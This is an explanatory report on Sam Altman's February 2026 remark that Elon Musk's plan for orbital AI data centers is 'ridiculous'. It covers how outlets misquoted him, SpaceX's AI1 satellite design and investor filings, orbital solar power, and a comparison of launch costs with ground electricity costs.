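# Sam Altman's dismissal of Elon Musk's plan for AI data centers in space

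## What did Altman say, and what is a data center in space?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of linked satellites, that runs artificial intelligence (AI) chips on solar power. Elon Musk wants to build them, and SpaceX, the rocket company he runs, applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio use of US satellites, approved the request on 25 November 2026, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Between the application and the approval, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told an audience in India that the idea was "ridiculous" under present conditions.

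Altman dismissed Musk's plan at an Express Adda, a live interview session hosted by the newspaper *The Indian Express*. It took place in New Delhi on Friday 20 February 2026, on the sidelines of the India AI Impact Summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Anant Goenka of the *Express* interviewed him and asked about Musk's idea, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. Some of the audience laughed at the reply, according to an account carried by Business News Orange County (2026). The newspaper put the whole conversation on YouTube, and Express Audio released a 50-minute recording, *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), on 24 February.

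Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman fires back at Elon Musk's proposal for space-based data centers* quotes Altman's reply at length. The reply contains a verdict, two reasons and a forecast, which are best considered separately because different evidence applies to each.

Altman called the idea ridiculous "with the current landscape", but immediately added that "it will make sense someday". He did not say that physics rules it out, and his verdict could change if conditions do, for instance if rockets become much cheaper. Gizmodo's *Heated Rivals Musk and Altman Disagree on One More Thing* reports that he had floated the same idea himself on a podcast in 2025.

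Altman's main reason was money. He asked listeners to do "the very rough math" on "launch costs relative to the cost of power we can do on Earth". An operator in orbit gets free sunlight but has to pay to launch the solar panels, the chips and everything else on the satellite, while an operator on the ground pays for electricity every year. By this reasoning, orbit makes sense only if the launch costs less than the electricity it saves over the satellite's life. The quoted remarks give no figure for either cost and leave out the price of the chips, which an operator has to buy in either case.

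Then he raised the question of "how you are going to fix a broken GPU in space", given that "they do break a lot still, unfortunately". A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which most AI models run. In a data center on Earth, a technician can replace a faulty one. Altman introduced this point with "to say nothing of", so he meant it as a further difficulty beyond a cost comparison that he thought decisive by itself. Cheaper rockets would solve only part of the problem, because they would make it cheaper to replace a whole satellite but would not provide a way to fix a broken chip on a working one.

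Altman's last point was a forecast that orbital data centers are "not something that is going to matter at scale this decade". Events can prove this part right or wrong, but its terms are loose. The decade ends with 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, and Altman set no threshold for "at scale". *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman, 2026) cites a projection that technology companies will spend more than $5 trillion on data centers on Earth by the end of the decade. A few dozen satellites would be tiny by comparison. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* suggests counting more than 10% of additional data center capacity as a meaningful share, though Altman may have had a lower or higher threshold in mind.

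### How the remark changed in the retelling

Headlines often left out the condition. The heise online headline says without qualification that Altman called data centers in space ridiculous, and TechRadar's *Sam Altman says plans for data centers in space are 'ridiculous'* is similar. Tom's Hardware kept "for now". Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* has a different condition in its full headline, "for current AI computing needs", whereas Altman was talking about costs and repairs. A reader who saw only the shorter headlines would think that he had rejected the idea for good.

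News outlets reported the forecast less accurately. Gizmodo changed "this decade" to "within the next 10 years", a few lines above a quotation with the correct words. Cát Tiên, in *Sam Altman talks about the feasibility of AI data centers in space*, wrote that the idea would not be feasible for at least the next decade. Both versions move the deadline from about 2030 to 2036, making the prediction much bolder. Techzine's headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman expects no space-based data centers this decade*, keeps the right period but omits "at scale". Without that qualifier, the forecast was already wrong when Altman made it, at least if small systems count. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has 12 working satellites and has run the Qwen3 language model in orbit, as Forethought notes.

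Translation further distorted Altman's words. heise online translated them into German for its report, then back into English for the English version. There he complains that "Nobody is talking about how to repair a broken GPU in space," an accusation against the industry that he had not made. The error probably came from translating the idiom "to say nothing of" literally. Logos Press' *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Orbital Data Centers Idea "Absurd"* changes "current landscape" to "current level of development", which shifts the emphasis from economics to technology.

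Even the English-language quotations differ, though not in ways that change the argument. TechRadar, which credits Tom's Hardware for the story, quotes Altman as speaking of power "we can produce on Earth", where Tom's Hardware has "we can do". The second is clumsier and more likely to be what he said, since SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman defends AI’s resource consumption and ridicules Musk’s plan* (2026) also has it. SiliconANGLE cut the words about repair between the cost comparison and "we are not there yet" and joined the two, though its reporter mentions repair in paraphrase.

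A more serious mistake is to attribute the argument about radiation to Altman. It comes from Anton Shilov, who wrote the Tom's Hardware article and added after the quotations that the most advanced AI chips are not hardened against radiation and so "cannot survive in space". The summary at the top of the TechRadar article puts this claim directly beneath Altman's forecast, so it is easy to take for one of his reasons, but his quoted words do not mention radiation. The claim is too sweeping, because according to Forethought, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced in March 2026 a GPU module meant for use in space. The launch price in the Tom's Hardware article, $5.6 million for 800 kg, or $7,000 per kilogram, is also Shilov's figure, not Altman's.

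Market Realist's *Sam Altman calls Elon Musk's plan to run AI from space 'ridiculous'* (2026) contains the oddest error. It attributes to Altman the prediction that space will be the cheapest place to generate AI computing power "within 2 to 3 years", which is the opposite of his position. Fox Business makes clear that the prediction is Musk's.

### From the building to the satellite

On Earth, an AI data center is a large building, or a campus of several, full of computers in metal racks. One widely used rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, links 72 GPUs closely enough for them to work on a single problem. It weighs between 1,360 and 1,472 kg, according to Tom's Hardware, not counting the building's network, power and cooling equipment. It draws about 120 kilowatts (kW), roughly the average use of a hundred American homes. The largest sites need a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, which would run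 about 8,000 of these racks if none of the power went to cooling.

The rest of the building serves the racks. Electricity comes from the grid or from generators on the site. Transformers lower its voltage, and batteries cover short interruptions. The computers turn almost all of that electricity into heat, which pumps and fans carry to chillers or cooling towers, which release it into the outside air. Some cooling systems evaporate water to do this, which is one source of complaints about AI's water use. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in the same interview that the data centers behind ChatGPT had largely moved away from the practice. Fiber-optic cables connect the racks to one another and to customers, drives store the data, and staff replace whatever fails.

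An orbital data center uses much the same computers as one on the ground but replaces most of what surrounds them. SpaceX and Nvidia plan to put a version of the NVL72 design, adapted for space, on SpaceX's first data center satellite, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. Solar panels replace the grid connection, and batteries supply power any time the satellite is in the Earth's shadow.

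Radiators replace the chillers. A spacecraft radiator is a panel that receives heat from the electronics, usually through a loop of pumped fluid, and emits it as infrared light. This is the only way to cool the electronics continuously, because there is no air or water outside to carry the heat away. A vacuum insulates, which is why a thermos flask has one in its wall. People often assume that space cools computers by itself because it is cold, and *Elon Musk’s bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026) misleadingly says that the environment "keeps the tech cool". SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counts radiators among the major costs of a data center in space, along with solar arrays and launch.

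Instead of cables, laser beams can carry data between satellites, and radio or laser links connect the satellites to stations on the ground. A satellite in low orbit crosses the sky above any one station in minutes, so a steady connection requires handing the traffic from satellite to satellite.

A data center in space has nothing to replace the on-site technician. Operators can restart a computer from the ground, or switch to a spare if the satellite carries one. SemiAnalysis lists recovery from faults that would normally need hands-on repair among the problems engineers have yet to solve.

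### Low Earth orbit and the dawn-dusk orbit

Low Earth orbit covers altitudes up to about 2,000 km. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), SpaceX's planned satellites would measure 70 to 75 m, about the length of a jumbo jet, and fly between 500 and 1,002 km. A rocket needs less energy to reach these heights than higher orbits, and signals take only a few thousandths of a second to travel straight up and back.

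The drawback is that many orbits pass through the Earth's shadow. A satellite at 500 km circles the planet about every 95 minutes, and on many orbits it spends up to 36 of those minutes in the dark. To keep the chips running, an operator would need batteries for that time and extra solar panels to recharge them.

A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this. It passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so the ground below the satellite is always near sunrise or sunset. Seen from the sun, the satellite travels around the rim of the Earth and rarely goes behind it.

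The plane of an ordinary orbit does not turn to follow the sun. As the Earth moves around the sun, a plane that faces the sun squarely in March would be nearly edge-on to it by June, and the satellite would then pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. But the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly turns the orbit's plane. Engineers choose the altitude and tilt so that the plane turns 360 degrees a year, or just under one degree a day, to keep pace with the sun. An orbit that does this is called sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the one that follows the line between day and night.

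Google chose a dawn-dusk orbit for Project Suncatcher, its own plan for satellites with AI chips, as Forethought reports. When Google announced the project in November 2025, it said that a solar panel "in the right orbit" can produce up to eight times as much electricity as one on Earth, almost without a break. For part of the year, around one of the solstices, the tilt of the Earth's axis still causes a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 500 km to pass through the Earth's shadow on each lap, for up to about 20 minutes.

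## What does Musk plan to build?

SpaceX wants to put enough AI satellites into orbit that their computing power would eventually exceed that of every data center on the ground. It calls the constellation Starmind. In January 2026 the plan was little more than a licence application. By December SpaceX had a satellite design and Nvidia had unveiled a computer for it, though some of the numbers had changed.

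SpaceX's application to the FCC described an "orbital data-center system" that would run on sunlight and pass data by laser, according to LexisNexis, but left out how many launches of Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, the system would need. Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* quotes the application as calling the constellation "a first step towards a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the whole energy output of its star.

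### The merger memo

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk explained the purchase in a memo on SpaceX's website, quoted in Scientific American. He argued that progress in AI depends on large data centers on Earth, which need "immense amounts of power and cooling", and proposed moving the computers to orbit. The merger helped by bringing the rockets, the satellite factory and a large user of AI chips into one company.

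The memo also contains the calculation behind most of what SpaceX has since published about the plan. If SpaceX launches a million metric tons of satellites a year, and each ton carries 100 kW of computing power, it adds 100 GW of capacity a year. A metric ton is 1,000 kg, so the satellites can weigh only 10 kg for each kilowatt of computing power. That 10 kg has to include the chips, solar panels, radiators, frame, thrusters and lasers.

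TechSpot attributes the sum to an email to employees and Telecompetitor attributes it to the memo, but the two are probably the same text. Musk had published the sum by 2 February, 18 days before Altman spoke in New Delhi. SpaceX later presented it to investors as a company goal.

The plan calls for launching far more mass than anyone has launched before. In 2025 SpaceX launched just over 2,200 tons, more than 80% of the world's total, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A million tons would be about 450 times as much. The computing goal is also far beyond current practice. Colossus and Colossus II, the two data center complexes that SpaceX acquired with xAI, together provide about 1 GW.

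In the memo, Musk proposed launching Starship every hour with 200 tons on board, or about 1.75 million tons a year. He described the AI satellites as a "forcing function" that would push SpaceX to make the rocket rapidly reusable. He also saw a way to launch a terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing a year from Earth. SpaceX has told investors that factories on the Moon could make millions more AI satellites from lunar materials.

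Musk wrote in the memo that the satellites would have "little operating or maintenance costs". They would have no electricity bill and no repair staff, but satellites wear out, and SpaceX acknowledges that it would have to launch replacements periodically. Some of each year's launches would therefore maintain the fleet rather than enlarge it.

### What SpaceX told investors

To sell shares to the US public, a company must file a Form S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. SpaceX first submitted a confidential draft. In April, The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that the draft warned orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasted this with Musk's claim at Davos in January that AI in space was a "no-brainer".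 SpaceX filed the public version on 20 May, the same day Bloomberg published *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). It filed an amended version on 1 June, which repeats the warning.

The contrast is less damning than it looked in the headlines. US securities law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, as The Star points out. The warning also covers SpaceX's plans for the Moon and Mars, and almost any company with an untried product would include a similar one. The filing's specific goals, and the conditions SpaceX attaches to them, are more useful than the warning.

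SpaceX expects to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". Its long-term goal is the one in the memo, 100 GW a year from about a million tons of satellites. SpaceX says this would take "thousands of launches" annually. The version of Starship now in testing should carry 100 tons, which works out to about 10,000 launches a year. SpaceX says the satellites need no fundamental advance in technology. It plans to develop them from its next Starlink internet satellite, the V3, with solar arrays that produce about five times as much power.

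SpaceX also told investors that a smaller version of the plan, about 10 GW a year, would still make an attractive business "with strong economic returns". On the same assumptions, that would take 1,000 launches a year, about six times the company's total for 2025. The filing doesn't give the prices or costs needed to check the claim about returns.

Several of the risk statements concern Altman's objections. SpaceX wrote that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without it, the company could still launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. SpaceX also conceded that the business depends partly on solar energy in orbit being cheaper than energy on Earth, so a breakthrough in nuclear power, for example, could undermine it. Altman had proposed much the same comparison, but SpaceX disagrees with him about the result.

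SpaceX also agrees with Altman that nobody will fix a broken GPU in space. It does "not anticipate servicing or repairing processors" there, and has warned that a failed component could permanently reduce capacity. It plans to test chips hard on the ground so that weak ones fail before launch, and to shift work from failed hardware to other satellites. SpaceX and Altman disagree about whether these measures are enough.

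SpaceX also expects its satellites to wear out before the computers on board, so it might have to discard chips that still work. This affects the cost comparison with data centers on the ground, where an operator can keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs.

SpaceX overstated one risk when it told investors that no one, including itself, had ever operated or attempted to operate AI computing in orbit. The Chinese Three-Body satellites had already run a language model there. SpaceX itself had launched a test satellite with an AI server for the startup Starcloud in November 2025, according to *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026). The statement is true only of computing on the scale SpaceX plans.

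### Terafab

The plan would also need far more AI chips than SpaceX can buy today. The company orders GPUs as it needs them and has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers. In March 2026 it announced Terafab, a chip factory it wants to build with the carmaker Tesla, which Musk also runs. The US chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what the 100 GW plan would send to orbit.

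Terafab would make one type of chip for Tesla's cars and robots and another for satellites, and would design, manufacture and package both in a single plant. SpaceX and Tesla have so far agreed on a general framework but not on a schedule or budget, and neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project. SpaceX expects to keep buying a large share of its chips from other companies even if the factory succeeds.

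### AI1, the first satellite

Musk presented the first satellite design, AI1, on 8 June 2026, a few days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading. He did so in a 30-minute video on X, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). AI1 replaced the "AI Sat Mini", a design from earlier in the year whose solar arrays would have spanned about 180 m (Michigan Public, 2026).

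AI1 is much smaller. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists a wingspan of 70 m, a height of 20 m, and computers that draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. According to TechSpot (2026), Musk compared this to one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws about 140 kW. Each satellite would therefore do roughly the work of one rack on Earth.

Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) calculates that a million such satellites would provide 120 GW. If SpaceX met its goal of adding 100 GW a year, it would reach a million satellites in about 14 months, and would then need either much larger satellites or permission to launch more. It seems to expect both, since it told investors that there could be "potentially millions of satellites" and that their power would grow from an initial 100 kW or so.

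The solar panels can produce 150 kW, at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026). That implies about 600 square meters of panel, or a little more than two tennis courts. At peak, the computers alone would use the panels' entire output, leaving nothing for the pumps, lasers and other equipment, so the average of 120 kW is the safer figure for calculations.

**Cooling.** AI1 has a liquid-fed radiator, with spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids because a puncture could drain the coolant. SpaceX plans to keep the solar panels facing the sun and the radiators facing deep space. It says this would cut the electricity used for cooling to about a tenth of what a data center on Earth uses. That estimate covers only the electricity, not the size or weight of the radiator.

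The AI satellites would use lasers to connect to the Starlink network, which would send the results to the ground, according to Notebookcheck. This part of the design has the most experience behind it, since Starlink satellites carried a total of more than 23,000 lasers in March 2026. AI1 would fly in a dawn-dusk orbit at about 600 km.

**Mass.** SpaceX's page doesn't list a mass for AI1, but it gives 70 kW of computing per ton. That implies a satellite of about 1.7 tons if SpaceX used the average power, or 2.1 tons if it used the peak. Each kilowatt the satellite can sustain would need 14 kg in the first case and 18 kg in the second.

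Either way, AI1 is heavier than the 10 kg per kilowatt in Musk's calculation. At 70 kW per ton, a million tons of satellites would provide 70 GW instead of 100. This doesn't by itself discredit the long-term target, since AI1 is a first model and SpaceX may well make later versions lighter. But launch cost rises in proportion to mass, so at any given launch price, each kilowatt of computing on the published design would cost at least 40% more to launch than the memo's figure implies.

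### Kyber Galaxy, the computer inside

SpaceX says that AI1 can carry chips from any maker, but the first satellite will use Nvidia's. On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that the satellite's computer would be based on its Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after the GB200 and GB300 racks. It acknowledged that orbit imposes "dramatically different constraints" on power, heat, data links and reliability. On 1 December, Nvidia introduced the redesigned system, Kyber Galaxy, which it developed with SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026).

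Nvidia offers Kyber Galaxy in two performance classes, one comparable to the NVL72 and the other to the much smaller NVL4. It is meant for running finished AI models to answer requests (inference), not for building them (training). Nvidia describes the design as "space-qualified" and supplies only the computer. Its partners have to provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. Nvidia's involvement is good evidence that suitable chips will exist, but little evidence that the rest of the satellite will work or pay for itself.

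The redesign matters most for weight. The GB200 version of the rack weighs about 1.4 tons. In a satellite of 1.7 to 2.1 tons, a rack that heavy would leave only 300 to 700 kg for everything else, including 600 square meters of solar panels, the radiator and the frame. Either Nvidia has made the space version much lighter, or AI1 will weigh more than SpaceX's figures imply. A large reduction is plausible because much of a normal rack is metal and connectors that a satellite could do without, but Nvidia's product page gives neither a mass nor a power draw.

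### The dates to check

Musk and SpaceX have given dates for much of this. In the memo, quoted by Universe Today, Musk wrote that space would be "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute" within two to three years. Three days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, he narrowed this to 30 to 36 months. Ma reported that he also said SpaceX would, in five years, launch more AI capacity each year than the cumulative total on Earth.

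SpaceX plans to fly two AI1 prototypes in early 2027 and bring production close to 1 GW a year by the end of that year, according to a company roadmap described in an article on Webull, a share-trading site. SpaceX says on its website that a new factory in Bastrop, Texas, could start producing and deploying thousands of satellites "as soon as late 2027".

| Prediction | Source and date | When to check |
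|---|---|---|
| Two AI1 prototypes in orbit | SpaceX roadmap, 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Production approaching 1 GW a year | SpaceX roadmap, 2026 | Late 2027 |
| Deployment of AI satellites begins | S-1 amendment, 1 June 2026 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Space is the cheapest place for AI computing | Musk's memo, 2 February 2026 | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| Space is the "most economically compelling place to put AI" | Musk interview, 5 February 2026 | August 2028 to February 2029 |
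| More AI launched each year than the total on Earth | Musk interview, 5 February 2026 | February 2031 |

The predictions about cost do not strictly contradict Altman's forecast, because orbit could become the cheapest place for new AI computers in early 2029 and still hold very few of them at the end of the decade. The prediction for 2031 is harder to reconcile with his view. Although 2031 falls just after the decade ends, a company that launched more computing power in a year than the whole Earth possessed would almost certainly have launched a great deal the year before.

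An earlier test will be the late 2027 target of producing 1 GW a year, which would require about 8,300 AI1 satellites annually. SpaceX's plant in Redmond, Washington, currently makes about 70 Starlink satellites a week, or about 3,600 a year, so the company would have to more than double that rate with a satellite it has yet to fly.

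## Why put AI computers in orbit at all?

When Altman compares launch costs with the cost of power on Earth, he assumes that companies can buy that power. Musk doubts that they can, because he expects shortages of electricity, gas turbines and permits to soon stop companies from building enough data centers on the ground. He also argues that solar panels produce far more energy in space.

The argument for orbit looks strongest at the scale SpaceX has in mind. The company hopes to add 100 GW of computing each year. *To Boldly Go*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), quotes SpaceX's estimate that running 100 GW nonstop would use about a fifth as much electricity as the US generated in 2025. On the ground, SpaceX would have to find that much more electricity every year.

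### More sunlight, and steadier

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the sun. About 1,000 watts reaches the ground at noon under a clear sky, and manufacturers rate their panels at that level. Night, cloud and low sun reduce the average much further. In Forethought's cost model, a panel at a good site on Earth produces 28 to 32% of its rated output over a year, while a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces 95% of its maximum output in orbit.

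AI1's panels produce 250 watts per square meter, about 18% of the sunlight that hits them. If they averaged 95% of that in orbit, each square meter would produce about 237 watts. At a good site on Earth, the same panels would peak at about 184 watts per square meter and average 51 to 59, so they would produce 4 to 4.6 times as much energy in orbit.

Forethought gives a wider range, 3 to 5 times. The advantage may be smaller than the calculation suggests, because radiation degrades cheap silicon cells, the kind Starlink uses, by about 8% a year. Over five years, that would cut the advantage to between 3.3 and 3.8 times, assuming the panel on the ground did not age. Google's figure of up to eight times probably refers to a cloudier place, since it would fit a panel on Earth that averages only 16% of its rated output.

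Steady sunlight in orbit also reduces the need for batteries. For a data center on Earth that runs on solar power alone, Forethought assumes 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt of demand, enough for more than three days of bad weather. Adding a gas turbine that runs a tenth of the time reduces this to 12 kilowatt-hours, but the operator then has to buy the turbine and its fuel.

The amount of sunlight a satellite receives depends heavily on its orbit. The International Space Station and most Starlink satellites fly in low orbits where they are in sunlight only about 60% of the time. According to Nishball and colleagues, the average sunlight there is about 800 watts per square meter. That is less than three times what a good site on Earth would receive, and the operator would also have to pay for batteries.

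Published estimates tend to understate the darkness in a dawn-dusk orbit. Nishball and colleagues allow for up to 35 minutes a day. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) assume none at 1,000 km because they treat the orbital plane as perpendicular to the sun's rays all year. At roughly AI1's altitude, a satellite spends about five hours a day in the Earth's shadow on the worst days near a solstice. It spends none there for most of the year, so Forethought's 95% is still a reasonable average. But for the weeks around that solstice, the satellite needs batteries or the operator has to run the chips at lower power.

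### What slows building on the ground

A new data center in the US can wait five to seven years for a grid connection. In PJM, the regional grid that serves northern Virginia, the wait is about seven years, according to Nishball and colleagues. They also estimate that the power US grids can reliably supply beyond peak demand and required reserves fell from 70 GW in 2021 to 18 GW in 2025 and about 16 GW in 2026. They expect this margin to disappear in 2027 and become a shortfall of about 40 GW by 2030.

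Many developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity, usually from gas. According to Forethought, xAI brought its Memphis data center online in 122 days this way. But GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the main turbine makers, have limited capacity for projects due before the end of the decade. A gas plant also needs an air pollution permit, which can delay a project even after the developer has secured turbines.

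Local opposition also makes it harder to build data centers on Earth. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, reported the cancellation of Digital Gateway, a large project in Virginia by the data center company QTS, and argued that land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. By mid-2025, local resistance had blocked or delayed US projects worth $98 billion, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cited June reports that builders had started work on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026.

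Putting data centers in orbit avoids most local permitting. SpaceX waited about ten months for a single FCC licence that covers its whole constellation, whereas each data center on the ground needs its own set of permits. SpaceX still needs launch approval, but from a federal agency rather than dozens of counties. Forethought also points out that no one can walk up to a satellite and steal the AI model on it, though an enemy with the right weapons could destroy the satellite more easily than a building.

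### The chip shortage

More electricity is useful only to a company with chips to run on it, and SemiAnalysis argues that chips are now harder to get than power. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) trace much of the problem to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have been moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometer manufacturing process, which phone and laptop makers also use. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

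TSMC can't expand quickly because it has to build cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before it can install machines. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected the company to fall short of demand for two more years. Memory is also scarce. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which needs about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so every factory line that switches to it produces less memory.

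Moving data centers to orbit would not solve a company's chip shortage. It may make the shortage slightly worse, since Nishball and colleagues assume that an operator needs about 20% more chips as spares in orbit, compared with up to 5% on the ground.

They also estimate that each gigawatt of AI computing requires 354,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. At that rate, SpaceX's long-term goal of 100 GW a year would take about 35 million wafers. That is roughly twice TSMC's entire annual output, although more than 60% of the wafers would be for memory, which other companies make. Musk accepts that chips are a limit, which is why he wants to build Terafab.

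### When would orbit be necessary?

Nishball and colleagues conclude that AI companies would need orbit only if demand outran every source of power on Earth, and if factories could make enough chips to meet that demand. They compare the fear of running out of power to the fear of running out of oil in the 1970s. When easy oil became scarce, prices rose and producers turned to deposits that had been too expensive before. Data center developers can do something similar with electricity:

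| Source of power | What it could supply | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | Enough, with new power plants, for about 106 GW of data centers worldwide in 2027 | Long waits and a shrinking US reserve margin |
| Converted bitcoin mines and other sites that already have power | 8 to 10 GW in the next few years | Few suitable sites |
| Power plants at the data center | 26 GW already confirmed by the end of 2030, mostly in the US | Turbine backlogs and air permits |
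| New factories for turbines, transformers and other equipment | No fixed ceiling | Special steel, copper, skilled labor and rising cost |

With all of these, Nishball and colleagues think data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030. The higher number is optimistic because it includes sources of capacity they have not yet identified. But construction on the ground could fall well short of it and still leave plenty of room for the chips available. Forethought also doubts that power is a hard limit, since developers can go off the grid with a mix of gas, solar panels and batteries if they are willing to pay more.

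SemiAnalysis also modeled an "Elon Musk scenario" in which orbital data centers are necessary. In this scenario, new data center construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades. Chip production keeps growing, with Terafab adding about a million wafers a month by 2040. As a result, companies have chips but nowhere on Earth to run them, so they launch hundreds of gigawatts of computing capacity a year.

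This scenario assumes the slump in ground construction. The model shows how large the market for orbital computing could become if Musk is right about the limits on Earth, but it isn't independent evidence that he is. The scenario also requires those limits to hold almost everywhere. Most of the evidence for them comes from the US, and a company that can't get power in Virginia could try another state or country before it tried space.

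### Which was scarcer in autumn 2026?

Industry opinion was divided for much of the year over whether chips or power was the bottleneck for AI data centers. On an early 2026 earnings call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him, when he asked about power, that they had started work on it five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Yu (2026) took the opposite view in June in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*. But the concern Yu described at two Taipei trade events was whether electricity would arrive on time and come from clean sources, not whether there was enough of it.

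Wei gave a broader answer that month, describing bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, manufacturing equipment and suppliers, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, Wang (2026) quotes him as saying that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck", though customers already wanted more than it could make.

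On its 15 October earnings call, TSMC said it had looked at its customers' finances, their progress in building data centers and the power available to them, and still found that demand exceeded supply. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean news report. Wei said that the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

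TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong. But it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion this year and would lose heavily if its customers had nowhere to run the chips. It took that risk seriously enough to send a team to the US to check on construction and power.

Sales figures support the same conclusion. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. This doesn't prove that every chip has a powered rack, but customers would be unlikely to double their spending if large numbers of chips were sitting idle. Power remained a serious worry, and The Week's *Data centers* (2026) called data centers "a physical drag on the AI boom" on 20 October. On balance, chips still seem to have been the tighter limit worldwide.

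That could change by 2028, the earliest date for SpaceX's first deployments. TSMC plans to start production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at an additional 3-nanometer factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). Over the same period, the US grid shortfall is likely to grow. The research firm Gartner predicts that access to power, rather than chips, could be the bottleneck by 2030, according to *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026).

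If chip production catches up while power gets scarcer, Musk's argument will be stronger than when Altman dismissed it. But Nishball and colleagues expect chips to stay scarce, with some relief between 2032 and 2034. If they are right, orbital data centers would have to compete with those on the ground for a limited supply of chips through the rest of the decade.

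## Does the cost of launch outweigh the cost of power on Earth?

At today's launch prices it does, though Altman gave no figures for his "very rough math". Even with Musk's own estimate of a satellite's weight, launching one kilowatt of computing costs nearly six times as much as the electricity it would use on the ground in five years. SpaceX expects launch to become far cheaper, so much of the argument is about how low the price must fall for orbit to break even. Estimates of that price range from about $50 to several hundred dollars per kilogram, depending on the satellite's weight and what else the comparison includes.

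### The sum for one kilowatt

Chips that draw one kilowatt continuously use 8,760 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year, or 43,800 kWh over five years, the lifetime most analysts assume for an AI satellite. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kWh, an operator on the ground would pay about $2,630 for that electricity.

Musk's merger memo puts the satellite mass at 10 kg per kilowatt of computing. Forethought uses about $1,500 per kilogram as the current cost of reaching orbit, so launching that mass would cost about $15,000. To match the cost of electricity on Earth, the launch would have to cost $2,630, or about $263 per kilogram.

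Six cents per kilowatt-hour is on the low side for the US, but data centers don't run at full power all the time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, modeled a typical 1 GW data center with electricity at 8.34 cents. It added 14% for cooling and other overhead and assumed that the site uses 71% of its capacity on average. With those figures, powering a kilowatt of capacity for five years costs about $2,960, and the break-even launch price is $296 per kilogram. Nishball and colleagues assume 8.7 cents, more overhead and higher chip utilization, which raises the power cost to about $4,100 and the break-even price to $410.

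A company that can't wait for the grid pays more for electricity. Nishball and colleagues put power from on-site generators at 11 to 17 cents per kWh. At 17 cents, a kilowatt running nonstop would cost about $7,450 over five years. With a satellite as light as Musk's, orbit would then break even at a launch cost of $745 per kilogram, about half of today's $1,500. Electricity on Earth would have to cost 34 cents per kWh to justify today's launch cost.

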